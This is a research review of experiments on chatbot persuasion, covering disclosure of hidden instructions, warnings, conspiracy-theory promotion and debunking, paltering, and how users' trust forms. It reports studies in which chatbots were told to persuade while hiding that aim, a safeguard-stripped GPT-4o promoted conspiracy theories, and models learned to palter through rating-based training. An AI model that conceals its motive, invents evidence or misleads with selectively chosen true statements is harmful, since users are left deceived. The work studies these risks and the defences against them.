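The expert may be the most important difference. People might see as little point in arguing with an expert as with an AI, because an expert presumably has firm views and knows more than they do. Boissin and colleagues' transcripts fit this idea. Participants used a slightly narrower vocabulary with the AI, but the study found no clear difference in the words they used to connect arguments. If people argued about equally with both speakers, then by Tomaino and Jung's explanation both should persuade about equally well.

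Arguing back may also protect people from persuasion less in a factual dispute than in a matter of taste. Someone who prefers to exercise in the evening can draw on years of experience that no chatbot can refute, so arguing back brings up good reasons for keeping that view. Someone who thinks the moon landings were faked can also object, but the chatbot can answer each objection with evidence.

The chance to object explains the result for written messages most directly. Readers in the label experiment could argue only in their heads, so the other side's willingness to change its mind made no difference. The two rounds of conversation in the debunking experiment allowed only a little argument.

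Researchers could separate these explanations by telling people that the same chatbot is an AI, an expert or another participant, and having them discuss either exercise or a factual question with it. If expert status matters, people should argue more with the participant than with the expert on both topics. If the topic matters, the AI's advantage over the participant should be smaller for the factual question.

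Even if Tomaino and Jung are right, their finding does not explain why AI was more persuasive than champion debaters, because participants did not know whether they faced an AI or a debater. AI might have an additional advantage if people know it is an AI, at least when they discuss their preferences.

### The persuasion knowledge model

Marian Friestad and Peter Wright published the persuasion knowledge model in 1994 to explain how people cope with advertisers, salespeople and others who want to influence them. In this model, people gradually learn what persuaders want, which tactics they use and how to respond. They use this knowledge only when they recognise that someone is trying to persuade them.

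Recognizing a speaker's motive can change how people interpret the same words. It gives them a reason to check the message, though not necessarily to reject it. A customer trying on a coat may take a shop assistant's compliment as an honest opinion until she remembers that the assistant earns a commission. She might then ignore the compliment, look more closely at the stitching or ask a friend. She might also buy the coat anyway, because it fits and she needs one.

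The model predicts that revealing a motive will matter most when people have not already thought of it. A notice that a car advertisement is meant to sell cars would change little. A chatbot's motive is less obvious. According to the Marketing Science Institute's *Can Robots Persuade People to Buy Products?*, people do not see artificial agents as having goals, intentions or free will. *Receptive to AI* (2025) reports four experiments with 2,116 people, in which readers found messages that opposed their views less biased and less intended to persuade when they came from an AI. In Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, the researcher Zakary Tormala says people are more open to opposing views that come from an AI.

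People who think a chatbot has no motive may be right about the program, but the company or campaign that writes its system prompt can have one.

### Disclosing the instructions

A third group in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* was told about the chatbot's motive as well as that it was an AI. Before the conversation, participants saw a card saying that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion and which position it would argue for. The card also quoted the instructions, including the order to hide the attempt. This group's support for the policy rose by 6.3 points, about half as much as in the other two groups. The interval for the reduction, compared with the group that saw only the AI label, was 4.4 to 9.3 points.

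The chatbot could not have caused this difference, because it had the same instructions in every conversation and no information about who had seen the card. People who had seen the card were more aware afterwards that someone had tried to persuade them. They also reported looking for flaws and thinking of objections more often, by about half a point on a seven-point scale. They found the chatbot colder and more manipulative but were hardly any angrier. They wrote slightly more messages than the unlabelled group, so they did not resist by ending the conversation early.

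The researchers had presented the chatbot to all three groups as outreach from "a campaign promoting this policy", which strongly hinted at its motive. The hint evidently put people on guard less than an explicit statement did, perhaps because the chatbot behaved like a helpful source of information once the conversation began.

The card may also have worked for other reasons. It revealed the goal, the method and the instruction to hide the goal, so people may have reacted mainly to the dishonesty. Some may have understated how much they changed their minds because they did not want to look easily led. Researchers could check for this by measuring something participants do not connect with the experiment, such as which of several campaigns they support a week later.

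A campaign has a reason not to disclose its instructions, even if the law allows it to persuade. People who saw the card considered the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties against it. The AI label alone did not cause this reaction.

### A general warning

A campaign may not disclose how it has instructed its chatbot, but anyone can warn the public about chatbots in general. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans to test a short warning that language models can sound confident while being wrong, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side. Participants then talked with a chatbot that argued against their position. For people near the middle of the scale, the researchers chose the chatbot's side at random. The first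 experiment used GPT-4.1 and concerned housing policy. The second used Grok 4.5 and covered 15 political questions.

The warning reduced the change in people's views by 48% (interval 37% to 60%). In the second experiment, also telling some participants which side the chatbot would argue for added little. The reduction was 3.5 points with this information and 3.2 points without it, although both estimates were uncertain.

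The warning's effect looks smaller when measured in points. People who saw no warning moved by 8.4 points, and the warning reduced the change by 2.1 points on average, or about a quarter. This differs from the average percentage reduction because averaging points gives more weight to topics that produced larger changes. The 8.4-point figure is very uncertain, with an interval from 0.5 to 16.3. A cautious reader might expect such a warning to remove between a quarter and a half of the change.

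However, the chatbot usually argued against people's first answers, so some of that change was probably regression to the mean, which a warning cannot prevent. If 2 of the 8.4 points came from regression, the warning would have removed 2.1 of the remaining 6.4 points, or about a third of the persuasion.

The warning had little effect on people's general trust in generative AI, lowering it by an estimated 0.8 points out of 100, with an interval from a 2.4-point fall to a 0.7-point rise. People seem to have become more careful in the conversation without losing much trust in the technology. It is less clear whether they were responding to the motive, because the warning also mentioned honest mistakes, and people might resist a chatbot simply because it may be wrong.

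### Whether warnings also weaken accurate persuasion

A warning that made people resist every argument equally would do some harm, because the caution that protects someone from a misleading campaign could also stop them from giving up a false belief about vaccines. Orchinik and Rand leave open whether warnings have this effect. They ran their experiments on political subjects with reasonable arguments on both sides, and they call for tests on factual beliefs and on persuasion for socially useful purposes.

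In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) studied 2,144 Americans whose views on an economic question conflicted with the consensus among academic economists. Some thought, for example, that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing, and others that tax cuts pay for themselves. The researchers instructed GPT-4.1 to persuade them of the consensus view as effectively as it could without inventing evidence.

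Before the conversation, one group saw no information about bias. Another group read that AI systems may be biased despite their developers' efforts. Two other groups read that the model's training data favoured the political party they opposed. For one of these two groups, the researchers added true information about the politics of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and a photograph of him with Donald Trump or the Democrat Nancy Pelosi, whichever belonged to the opposing party.

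Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the stronger of the two partisan warnings, it fell by 0.86 points, 28% less (interval 16% to 40%), and the share of firm believers who completely reversed their view dropped from 34% to 22%. The milder partisan warning reduced the correction by 23%. Both weakened the correction more than a general statement about bias did, so people seem to react more strongly to a source on the other side than to one that may be unreliable.

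People who saw the strongest warning also wrote more and argued more, according to an AI that compared the transcripts in pairs. There was little sign that they simply dismissed the chatbot. Arguing back protected people's preferences about exercise in Tomaino and Jung's experiments, and here it seems to have protected economic beliefs that most specialists consider mistaken.

The partisan warning slightly lowered general trust in AI chatbots, by 0.10 standard deviations. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, this would be a fall of 2.5 points, close to the largest fall in Orchinik and Rand's interval. The two experiments' results on trust may therefore be more similar than their headline findings imply.

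These results show that a warning can make accurate arguments less persuasive, but not that Orchinik and Rand's warning would do so. Their warning did not accuse the chatbot of favouring the other party, an accusation that may make people defend their own side. A direct test would show their warning to half of the participants and then have a chatbot argue either accurately or misleadingly. For example, each kind of argument might move unwarned people by 10 points. If the warning cuts both effects to 5 points, it makes people harder to persuade but no better at judging arguments. If the accurate argument still moves them by 8 points and the misleading one by only 2, the warning has helped them tell the two apart.

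### Lower trust, larger donations

Distrust does not always make people less likely to do what a chatbot asks. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Gu and colleagues, 2026), 360 people talked for about three minutes with a chatbot that asked for money for an invented wildlife charity. Each person got one of eight chatbots, which were optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. The pessimistic ones had instructions never to mention hope and to focus on loss and death. Afterwards, participants divided a virtual €10 between the invented charity and another they had chosen at the start.

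People found the pessimistic chatbots less trustworthy and less competent and felt less attached to the cause, yet they tended to give more to it. At the same time, trust in the chatbot, its perceived competence and empathy with the cause all predicted how much people gave.

Trust can matter even when a less trusted chatbot raises more money, because an emotional appeal can make up for the lost trust. Suppose each extra point of trust goes with a donation €0.50 larger. A pessimistic chatbot that loses a point of trust would then lose €0.50 per donation. But if its talk of dying animals makes people sad or guilty enough to give an extra €1, it still raises €0.50 more overall from each donor.

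The evidence for this is weak, because the chatbot's overall personality did not measurably affect donations. Participants also had to donate the whole €10, so the experiment measured which charity they favoured rather than how generous they were. They rated their trust after dividing the money between the charities, and some may have reported more trust because they had just given more. The study is mainly a reason to measure what people do rather than rely on a trust questionnaire.

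### What people think the machine is

A trust rating also reveals little about why someone distrusts a chatbot. In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) looked for reasons in transcripts from the 2024 debunking experiments. Some participants who resisted the chatbot treated it as naive. One wrote, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." Another thought that it could not see nuance and that it believed whatever anyone told it.

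Wardle and colleagues use the term "negative anthropomorphism" for when people attribute an unflattering human quality to a chatbot, such as gullibility, and dismiss its arguments for that reason. Users also have their own theories about how chatbots work. Someone who imagines that a chatbot consults all available knowledge may defer to it, while someone who thinks its makers gave it a political slant may resist it before it makes any argument.

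The transcripts cannot show whether these ideas cause resistance, because a committed believer who has no answer to a piece of evidence may call the chatbot naive just to avoid giving in. DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment is stronger evidence because they randomly changed what people believed about the chatbot's politics and found that resistance changed too.

The quoted participants question the chatbot's judgement but do not accuse it of wanting to deceive them, though one might expect people discussing conspiracies to accuse it of being part of the plot. A few quotations cannot show how common each complaint was, but these fit the finding that people rarely think of an AI as having intentions.

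### Identity or motive

Chatbot users nearly always know that they are talking with a machine, but in factual or political discussions this knowledge hardly affects how much their views change. They seem to think much less about who wrote the chatbot's instructions and why. People who learn about the motive look for flaws and change their views less, but an ordinary conversation gives users little reason to start looking.

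The speaker's identity still matters in one respect, because people who think a machine cannot change its mind may not bother to argue with it, even when they disagree and do not suspect its motive. Warning them about hidden instructions might not help, but telling them that the chatbot is open to persuasion might.

These experiments also don't show whether people overlook motives more with chatbots than with human speakers, because none of them told participants that a supposed human had the same hidden instructions. Researchers could tell half of the participants that they were talking with a person and half that they were talking with an AI, then disclose the motive to some people in each group. If disclosure reduced persuasion much more for the AI, that would mean people are less alert to a machine's motives than to a person's. If it reduced persuasion equally in both groups, people probably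 tend to overlook the motives of anyone who is polite and well informed.

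## Whether people can tell true arguments from false ones

If strong arguments convince people more than weak ones, there is reason to be hopeful about persuasive chatbots, because anyone defending a true position usually has stronger arguments to choose from. When two equally capable chatbots take opposite sides of a factual question, the one that is right should win more people over. Its lead should grow as chatbots get better at finding the available arguments.

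Suppose two chatbots argue about a rumour that a water company covered up a chemical leak, when in fact there was no leak. The chatbot denying the rumour can cite clean test results, an ordinary week at the local hospital and a river full of living fish, all of which the other has to explain away. But listeners see only the evidence a speaker shows them, and the second chatbot could invent a laboratory report that looks as convincing as a real one. The truthful chatbot therefore has an advantage only if listeners notice invented evidence or something stops the other chatbot from using it.

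### One chatbot on both sides

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this argument in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. The original debunking experiments had recruited believers, so they could show only that a chatbot lowers belief. To compare raising belief with lowering it, the researchers asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and give their reasons for believing and doubting it. A language model screened out answers that expressed firm belief or rejection, and only people who then rated the theory between 25 and 75 out of 100 could take part.

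The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a chatbot that argued either for or against the theory. Participants could send up to ten messages before rating the theory again. Common topics included the assassination of John F. Kennedy, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and COVID-19.

| Experiment | Participants | Chatbot | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,092 | GPT-4o with its safeguards largely removed | Belief rose 13.6 points or fell 12.1 |
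| Second | 814 | Standard GPT-4o | Rise and fall again similar in size |
| Third | 818 | Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate and truthful arguments | Belief rose 4.8 points or fell 11.2 |
| Fourth | 1,272 | Four leading models with standard safeguards | No consistent advantage for truth, but GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote theories |

In the first experiment, the chatbot was slightly better at promoting theories than at debunking them, but with about 550 people in each group, the 1.5-point difference could easily be due to chance. Results were similar in the second experiment, which used OpenAI's usual safeguards.

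None of the experiments included a neutral conversation, so the effects of raising and lowering belief may be less similar than they look. If thinking about a theory for longer lowered belief by 2 points on its own, for example, the first chatbot's real effects would be 15.6 points upwards and 10.1 points downwards. The 25.7-point gap between the two groups is more reliable, because random assignment makes any such change about the same in both.

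The comparison also doesn't cleanly separate true arguments from false ones. Participants chose the theories themselves, and some of those theories may be partly true. The debunking chatbot could also make false claims. An AI fact-checker with web access scored each claim from 0 (completely false) to 100 (completely true). In the first experiment, 10% of the debunking chatbot's claims scored below 40, compared with 20% of the promoting chatbot's.

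In the fourth experiment, the researchers' instructions allowed the models to lie. GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote conspiracy theories. Refusing protects users, but it doesn't show that they can recognise a bad argument, because they never hear one. Each combination of model and direction of persuasion had only about 160 people. If their ratings varied as much as in the third experiment, an advantage for truth of up to about 5 points could have gone undetected in any single model.

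Truth may help human persuaders more than it helps chatbots. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes an experiment in which human and AI advisers argued for true or false answers. The advantage of a true answer was clearest when the adviser was human. A person defending a false answer may run out of things to say, while a chatbot can write a full case for almost anything. The AI's messages had a median length of 237 characters, compared with 56 for the human ones. The experiment's result also fits the quiz run by Liu and colleagues, in which Claude's lead over human persuaders was larger for wrong answers than for right ones.

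Sincerity does not seem to explain why truth helped. In the same experiment, true answers had a much larger advantage when advisers had to argue against their own first answers. If people were detecting sincerity, the advantage should have been largest when advisers believed what they were saying. However, the evidence for this difference was modest and only narrowly reached statistical significance.

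### Whether listeners notice false claims

There is little sign that listeners notice when a speaker's evidence is false. In the experiments that compared AI with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants whether their partner had lied or made things up. The answers were almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05).

Some people may have noticed a false figure and assumed it was an honest mistake, so they didn't feel lied to. But if people had regularly noticed when a speaker's facts were wrong, the correlation should have been much higher.

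In the conspiracy experiments, people often preferred the chatbot that was misleading them. In the first two experiments, they rated the promoting chatbot's arguments as stronger and found it more informative and collaborative than the debunking one. They rated the two about equally biased. Their trust in AI also rose more after talking with the promoting chatbot, even though the consent form included a warning that information in the study might not be accurate. In the third experiment, where the promoting chatbot had to be truthful, the difference in these ratings was smaller but did not disappear.

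Novelty may explain part of this. Most people already know the official account of a famous event, so a chatbot defending it repeats much that they have heard, while a chatbot promoting a conspiracy theory can offer surprising details. A user who judges a conversation by how much new information it contained would favour the chatbot promoting the conspiracy theory.

### Telling the chatbot to be truthful

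In the third experiment, the researchers instructed the chatbots in the system prompt to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The promoting chatbot then raised belief by 4.8 points (interval 2.8 to 6.9), about two thirds less than in the first experiment, while the debunking chatbot remained almost as persuasive as before. The promoting chatbot's average accuracy score for its claims rose from 77 in the second experiment to 90, close to the debunking chatbot's 91. The standard model must therefore have had the information it needed to avoid many of its false claims.

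Part of the drop came from conversations in which the chatbot did not do its job. In about 15% of cases it failed to argue for the theory. The researchers read 60 of these conversations and found that it often began by promoting the theory, then turned against it as it brought in accurate facts. These conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points on average. The effect of the remaining conversations follows from the overall average:

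0.854 × 8.1 − 0.146 × 14.4 ≈ 4.8

When the truthful chatbot did argue for a theory, it still raised belief by about 8 points, about 40% less than the 13.6 points in the first experiment. An early version of the paper reports a 58% reduction for these conversations, but its averages suggest that 58% is closer to the share of the effect that remained.

The chatbot may also have refused to promote theories mainly when they were hard to defend truthfully, which would leave easier theories on the promoting side. So the researchers generated its opening argument for both sides of each theory and kept only the theories it was willing to argue either way. Debunking was still more effective, by 3.2 points, but the interval ran from 0.2 to 6.1.

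These results support half of the hopeful argument, that a chatbot which has to rely on accurate evidence is more persuasive when it argues for the side that has more of it. But the instruction changed what the chatbot wrote, and nothing suggests that it made listeners better at telling true arguments from false ones. Listeners' protection depended on whoever wrote the system prompt, and a campaign that wants to mislead people can leave the instruction out. Developers can make that kind of campaign harder by training models to refuse such requests, as GPT-5.2 mostly did.

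The researchers did not randomly assign people to the truthful or the ordinary version, which weakens the comparison between experiments. Participants in the third experiment averaged 48 years old, compared with 59 in the first two, and the researchers had not filed a separate plan for the third. Still, if these younger participants had been harder to persuade in general, debunking should have worked less well on them too, but it worked no less well.

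Telling a chatbot to be persuasive may do less harm than telling it to promote a particular falsehood. In the British trials that compared chatbots with internet search, instructing the chatbot to use persuasive or flattering techniques made no difference to what participants came to believe.

### Misleading with true statements

The truthful chatbot could still promote conspiracy theories by paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. It could pick out suspicious facts, leave out their ordinary explanation, or place two true statements side by side so that one event seemed to have caused the other.

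Suppose a country vaccinates 240,000 doctors, and two in every thousand doctors die each year from all causes. That is 480 deaths a year, so even if the vaccine is harmless, about 40 doctors will die within a month of their injection. A chatbot arguing that the vaccine kills could give true accounts of ten of these deaths, with each doctor's age, hospital and date of death.

The chatbot has left out how many deaths to expect without the vaccine. Forty deaths among vaccinated doctors in a month would need no special explanation, but 90 could well mean the vaccine is dangerous. The chatbot could tell the same ten stories in either case, so they barely help the listener decide which is true. Yet ten deaths described one after another sound like strong evidence, especially to someone who assumes the chatbot chose them fairly.

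American University's *Insights and Impact* describes a real story of this kind, about a doctor who died after being vaccinated, although the vaccine was probably not the cause. The news reached millions of readers and slightly shifted their views.

Checking claims one at a time cannot catch an argument that misleads using only true claims. The AI fact-checker in the conspiracy experiments scored each claim without seeing the rest of the argument, so a misleading argument made of ten true stories about dead doctors would have received a perfect score.

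Even in the most accurate quarter of the promoting chatbot's conversations, belief rose by 13.4 points in the first experiment, 9.7 in the second and 8.2 in the third. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues see this as a sign of paltering (misleading people with true statements), which is plausible but hard to prove from averages. A conversation with 19 true claims and one completely false one scores 95, and the false one may be what changed the listener's mind. The accurate conversations may also have been about theories with more truth in them.

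To detect paltering, a fact-checker would have to work out what a fair account would have included and whether the conclusion would still hold with that added. This is much harder than checking a single fact. Two fact-checkers can easily agree that a doctor died in March, but they may disagree about which other facts a fair account of vaccine safety needs. Listeners can at least ask the chatbot for the best evidence against its position, or ask another chatbot that hasn't been instructed to take a side.

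Chatbots may also palter, or mislead with true statements, without being told to mislead. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that models paltered more often and more harmfully after training on people's ratings of their answers. Prompting a model to reason step by step before answering also increased paltering. Ratings probably have this effect because people reward answers that seem helpful and cannot mark an answer down for omissions they don't know about.

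### Who was persuaded

Across the conspiracy experiments, people who trusted AI more at the start changed their beliefs more, while frequent users of AI changed theirs less. The first three experiments showed no consistent pattern for trust when taken separately, so its influence is probably not large. The researchers did not assign people to trust AI or use it often, and frequent users may differ from others in age, education or interest in the subject.

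The resistance of frequent users counts against Maynard's suggestion that sophisticated users are more exposed. These users may have caught chatbots making mistakes and learned to doubt them. But in *Personalized to Persuade*, people who described themselves as familiar with AI were more likely to follow the assistant's advice against the experts. The two studies measured different things, one frequency of use and the other self-described familiarity. A person can use a chatbot every day to polish emails and learn little about how it goes wrong.

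A general inclination towards conspiracy theories made a more consistent difference. Before the conversation, participants answered 15 questions about whether powerful groups secretly control events. In each of the first three experiments, debunking was less effective relative to promotion among participants who scored higher. A chatbot that argues both sides equally well may therefore push such people towards conspiracy theories overall. Political ideology mattered only in the first experiment.

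True arguments did produce very large changes in belief more often than false ones, perhaps because a single fact can rule out a theory. If a theory says that an official gave an order at a secret meeting, proof that the official was in hospital at the time disproves it. A suspicious fact rarely proves a theory, because innocent explanations remain possible.

### Corrections

Everyone who had talked with a promoting chatbot received a correction before leaving the study. They first read that the AI might have used false or fabricated information, and confirmed that they understood this. They then talked with another chatbot, which had the full transcript of the first conversation and the first chatbot's instructions. Its task was to identify and rebut each false claim. Afterwards, participants typically believed the theory less than they had before the first conversation.

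This is encouraging, because people often keep believing misinformation after someone has corrected it. The correction also lowered belief substantially in the third experiment, where the promoting chatbot had made few false claims. Rebutting falsehoods can hardly explain the whole drop, so the second chatbot probably supplied missing context, or people reacted to learning that the first one had set out to persuade them.

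Few corrections outside a laboratory would be made under such good conditions. The second chatbot had each person's transcript and corrected the claims within minutes, before anyone had repeated them to a friend or built other beliefs on them. Participants also knew what the researchers now wanted them to think, and some may have lowered their ratings to avoid looking gullible. A test under less favorable conditions would give people a general correction a week later, written without access to their transcripts.

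Falsehoods have traditionally been easier to spread than to refute, because a lie takes a moment to make up and much longer to disprove. The American University article argues that AI can help remove this imbalance by explaining in real time why a claim is wrong. The corrections support that view. But AI also makes falsehoods easier to produce, and a person who has been misled must still reach the second chatbot. The experiments required participants to talk to it, but someone at home who has just had an informative and friendly conversation has little reason to look for a rebuttal.

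### What people pass on

Participants also wrote mock social media posts. Talking with the debunking chatbot made these posts considerably more accurate, while talking with the promoting chatbot had little effect on them. Most people who had moved towards a conspiracy theory on the rating scale did not promote it in their posts.

Concern for reputation is one possible explanation. Unlike a private rating on a slider, a post carries its author's name, so someone who is only 60% sure of a cover-up may not want to post about it. People who have just heard a convincing rebuttal can share it without embarrassment. If real posts follow the same pattern, a misleading chatbot would mostly influence only the people it talks to, while a truthful one might also influence their friends. However, these posts had no audience, and on some real platforms a dramatic accusation gets more approval than a careful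 rebuttal.

### Certainty, searching and time

The participants had no firm opinion on the theory they discussed, which made it possible to compare promoting it with debunking it. But people are often unsure because they know little about a subject, which also makes false claims harder to spot. A historian who has studied the Kennedy assassination would probably catch more of the chatbot's inventions. Promotion and debunking may therefore be equally successful only with undecided people. They still matter a great deal, since a misleading campaign would have the most to gain from persuading them.

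The conversation also took place inside the survey, with no search tool to check what the chatbot wrote. In ordinary life, someone who hears about a secret laboratory report can search for it and find that nobody else mentions it. In the British trials, searching led people towards true beliefs as effectively as chatbots did. If people use a search engine, it should therefore make a chatbot that invents evidence less persuasive. It should help less against paltering, because a search would confirm that each of the ten doctors had died.

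Because the researchers corrected participants immediately, they could not measure how long a false belief would have lasted. Debunking in the original experiments still had its full effect two months later. False beliefs might last as long, or they might fade faster as people come across evidence against them. Researchers could not ethically leave thousands of people misled about a vaccine or an election for two months. They could instead use harmless false stories, such as one about the origin of a board game, let half of the participants search freely, and ask everyone again before correcting them.

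## How trust in a chatbot forms and when people stop checking

People can discover that a chatbot invented its evidence by searching for it, but they have less reason to search when they trust the source. Researchers who followed people for days or weeks found that trust in a chatbot sometimes grew and sometimes stayed level. They did not test whether trust rose and fell with the chatbot's accuracy. In another experiment, researchers made a chatbot give wrong answers to about half of a set of puzzles, and people who consulted it accepted about four in five of the wrong answers.

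### Trust and reliance

In her 1986 essay "Trust and Antitrust", the philosopher Annette Baier separated trusting people from merely relying on them. For Baier, trusting someone means relying on their goodwill, and only trust leaves a person open to betrayal. Kant's neighbours relied on his regular habits to tell the time, so if he had overslept, he would have disappointed them but not betrayed them.

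People can rely on a chatbot without trusting it. Suppose a tenant gets a letter from her landlord at four and must reply by five. She thinks chatbots make up law, but she has no time to find a lawyer, so she asks a chatbot about her rights and sends the reply it drafts. If the advice is wrong, she will regret sending the reply, but she won't feel betrayed, because she didn't trust the chatbot in the first place.

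Trust is warranted when the source is reliable on the subject and the person has good reason to think so. The tenant's distrust may be unwarranted, because the chatbot may be very accurate about tenancy law. Relying on it can be sensible whether or not her distrust is warranted, since a flawed letter may harm her less than a missed deadline.

Gulati and Oliver (2026), in *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, argue that the features that make people trust a chatbot differ from those that make it trustworthy, and may conflict with them. For example, the EU's ethics guidelines call for transparency, but people might trust a chatbot less if it disclosed its error rate. Gulati and Oliver contrast chatbots with factory automation, where operators are trained and see how a machine performs before they depend on it. They suggest that people should think of a chatbot as a skilled salesperson working for the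 organisation that deploys it. This comparison gives users a reason to ask whose interests a chatbot serves, though it is an argument rather than an experimental finding.

### A witness or an instrument

Baier describes trust as reliance on another's goodwill. A chatbot may have no goodwill, so it is unclear whether anyone can trust one in this sense. Philosophers also disagree about whether believing a chatbot is like believing a witness or like reading an instrument.

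Those who favour the instrument view point out that a witness vouches for what she says. She knows that other people will depend on it, and they can blame her if she lies or is careless. A chatbot cannot take responsibility in this way. On this view, a user should rely on a chatbot only if there is evidence that it correctly answers the kind of question being asked, just as a nurse should rely on a thermometer only if its past readings have been accurate.

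Supporters of the witness view reply that a thermometer gives only a number, whereas a chatbot answers questions in sentences, offers reasons and responds to doubts. A speaker also doesn't have to believe something to pass on knowledge of it. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey gives the example of a teacher who privately rejects evolution but teaches it accurately, so her pupils learn the facts from her. If belief is unnecessary, a chatbot could be a source of testimony even if it has no beliefs.

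The disagreement over whether a chatbot is more like a witness or an instrument affects how much evidence a user needs before trusting it. Some philosophers think people may accept what a witness says unless they have a reason to doubt it, but hardly anyone would say the same of an untested instrument. Human witnesses can lose their reputation by lying, which gives listeners some protection. A chatbot risks no comparable loss, so it seems wiser to require evidence that it has been reliable in the past.

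The comparison with instruments has a weakness because a chatbot, unlike a thermometer, can follow hidden instructions. Someone who discovers that a campaign told a chatbot to conceal its goal can reasonably feel betrayed by the campaign, even if the chatbot is only an instrument.

### What makes a chatbot seem trustworthy

Researchers often divide perceived trustworthiness into competence, benevolence and integrity. In *Persuasion at First Sight?*, Ischen, Araujo and colleagues (2024) measured all three by asking people whether a recipe assistant was like a real expert, put their interests first and gave unbiased recommendations. Users can sometimes judge a chatbot's competence from results, but they can learn little from its answers about the intentions of whoever deployed it.

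Besides fluency and warmth, human likeness also affects trust. Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, cite a meta-analysis in which human-like cues in text chatbots had a small but reliable effect on people's responses. The effect was stronger on trust and rapport than on behaviour. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that human-like descriptions of AI can lead people to overestimate what it can do.

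Trust may build on itself as people become familiar with a chatbot. Carrillo and colleagues also cite research on AI advice in which people's earlier trust shaped their later trust, and their earlier reliance shaped their later reliance. If so, a good first week with a chatbot could influence how someone treats its advice long afterwards, even on subjects where it is less accurate.

### Five days of advice

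*Tailored to you* reports an experiment in which 992 people talked with a chatbot about personal relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of the chatbot. One kept no information between conversations, another received summaries of the participant's previous conversations, and the third received a profile based on a long survey.

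Participants found the chatbot more competent and useful as the days passed, and felt closer to it. Each rating rose by about 0.15 points per day, or roughly 0.6 points between the first day and the last. Participants clearly noticed the personalisation, but it did not measurably affect any of these increases.

On the first day, participants were less willing to take advice from the two personalised versions. The version with memory had no earlier conversations to draw on yet, so knowledge about the user cannot explain its result. But it had the same personalisation instructions as the survey version, and these may have made its advice less welcome. Willingness to take advice then rose in all three groups, fastest among users of the survey version.

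On the last day, the researchers also tested whether people relied too much on the AI. They asked participants to find new uses for a household object and offered them suggestions from the AI, some of which were impossible. Participants believed that part of their bonus depended on giving plausible answers. People who had used a personalised chatbot accepted impossible suggestions no more often than the others. Those whose chatbot had a memory accepted slightly more of the plausible ones, but this analysis was unplanned and the result could be due to chance.

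By the end, participants felt more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend, an acquaintance or an expert. In the groups without a survey profile, participants had also become less comfortable asking people. This could lead people to check a chatbot's advice less, because a friend is often the easiest person to ask whether it makes sense. However, the researchers measured comfort, not whether participants stopped consulting friends.

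The researchers assigned personalisation at random, so the experiment is good evidence that it had little effect on trust. The evidence that repeated use increased trust is weaker, because everyone used a chatbot every day. Some of the rise could have come from answering the same questions five times, or from wanting to seem consistent after spending hours on the study. A group that answered the daily questions after using the chatbot only once would help separate these explanations.

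### Three weeks of recipes and four weeks of debate

Ischen and colleagues found no such rise. Over 15 weekdays, 242 people in the Netherlands got recipes from a scripted text-based assistant that did not use a large language model. On days 5, 10 and 15, it also recommended a brand of lemonade. Average trust was 4.76, 4.74 and 4.81 on a seven-point scale.

Timing may partly explain the difference. The recipe study first measured trust on day 5, when the advice experiment was ending. If trust grows during the first few days and then levels off, that would fit both results. The assistants also differed. A scripted recipe service gives users less to discover than a chatbot that can discuss their family.

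Ischen and colleagues also expected people who used the assistant more often to trust it more, but found no such link. Nearly everyone used it almost every day, so there was little variation to study. The researchers analysed only people who completed all three questionnaires, about 60% of those who had finished the recruitment stage. Trust among people who had lost interest in the assistant could have developed differently.

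Participants' opinion of the lemonade brand rose from 4.55 to 4.91. When someone trusted the assistant more than usual on day 10, they tended to like the brand more than usual on day 15. This pattern did not appear between days 5 and 10, and higher trust never predicted a later increase in willingness to buy the lemonade. The study had no comparison group, so the higher opinion of the brand could also have come from seeing its name again. It therefore offers only slight evidence that trust in an assistant makes its recommendations more persuasive.

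Carrillo and colleagues followed 770 Italian adults through four weekly conversations about climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics. Each person used one of four chatbots throughout. Most remained about as convinced of their original arguments as before. People who trusted language models more reported larger changes of opinion from the conversations and found the chatbot more human-like.

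Trust was the strongest predictor of self-reported opinion change in this study, but it may not have caused any actual change, since people who admire chatbots may be more willing to say that one influenced them. The researchers treated trust as a stable trait, so their analysis does not show whether four weeks of conversation raised or lowered it. In the first three rounds of each conversation, the website also offered users ready-made replies, and some of these challenged the chatbot's accuracy, a reminder to check that many everyday chatbots don't provide.

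None of these studies varied the quality of the advice, so their trust ratings can't show whether users' trust was warranted. The ratings would look the same whether trust grew after five good answers or five pleasant but mistaken ones.

### Matching trust to accuracy

Trust is well calibrated when it rises and falls with accuracy. If a chatbot is right about 70% of the time on some kind of question, a well-calibrated user is about 70% confident in its answers. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) predicts that people with too much trust accept wrong recommendations and people with too little reject correct ones.

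*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) examines how closely users' confidence in a language model's answers matches the model's own. A model's confidence can be measured from the probabilities it assigns to possible answers, but users normally see only the text, which may sound equally certain whether the model's confidence is high or low. Participants read models' answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions, along with explanations, and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct.

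People generally overestimated the models' accuracy. In UC Irvine (2025), Steyvers calls the difference between what models know and what people think the models know the "calibration gap". He also describes a "discrimination gap", the difference between how well people and models can tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

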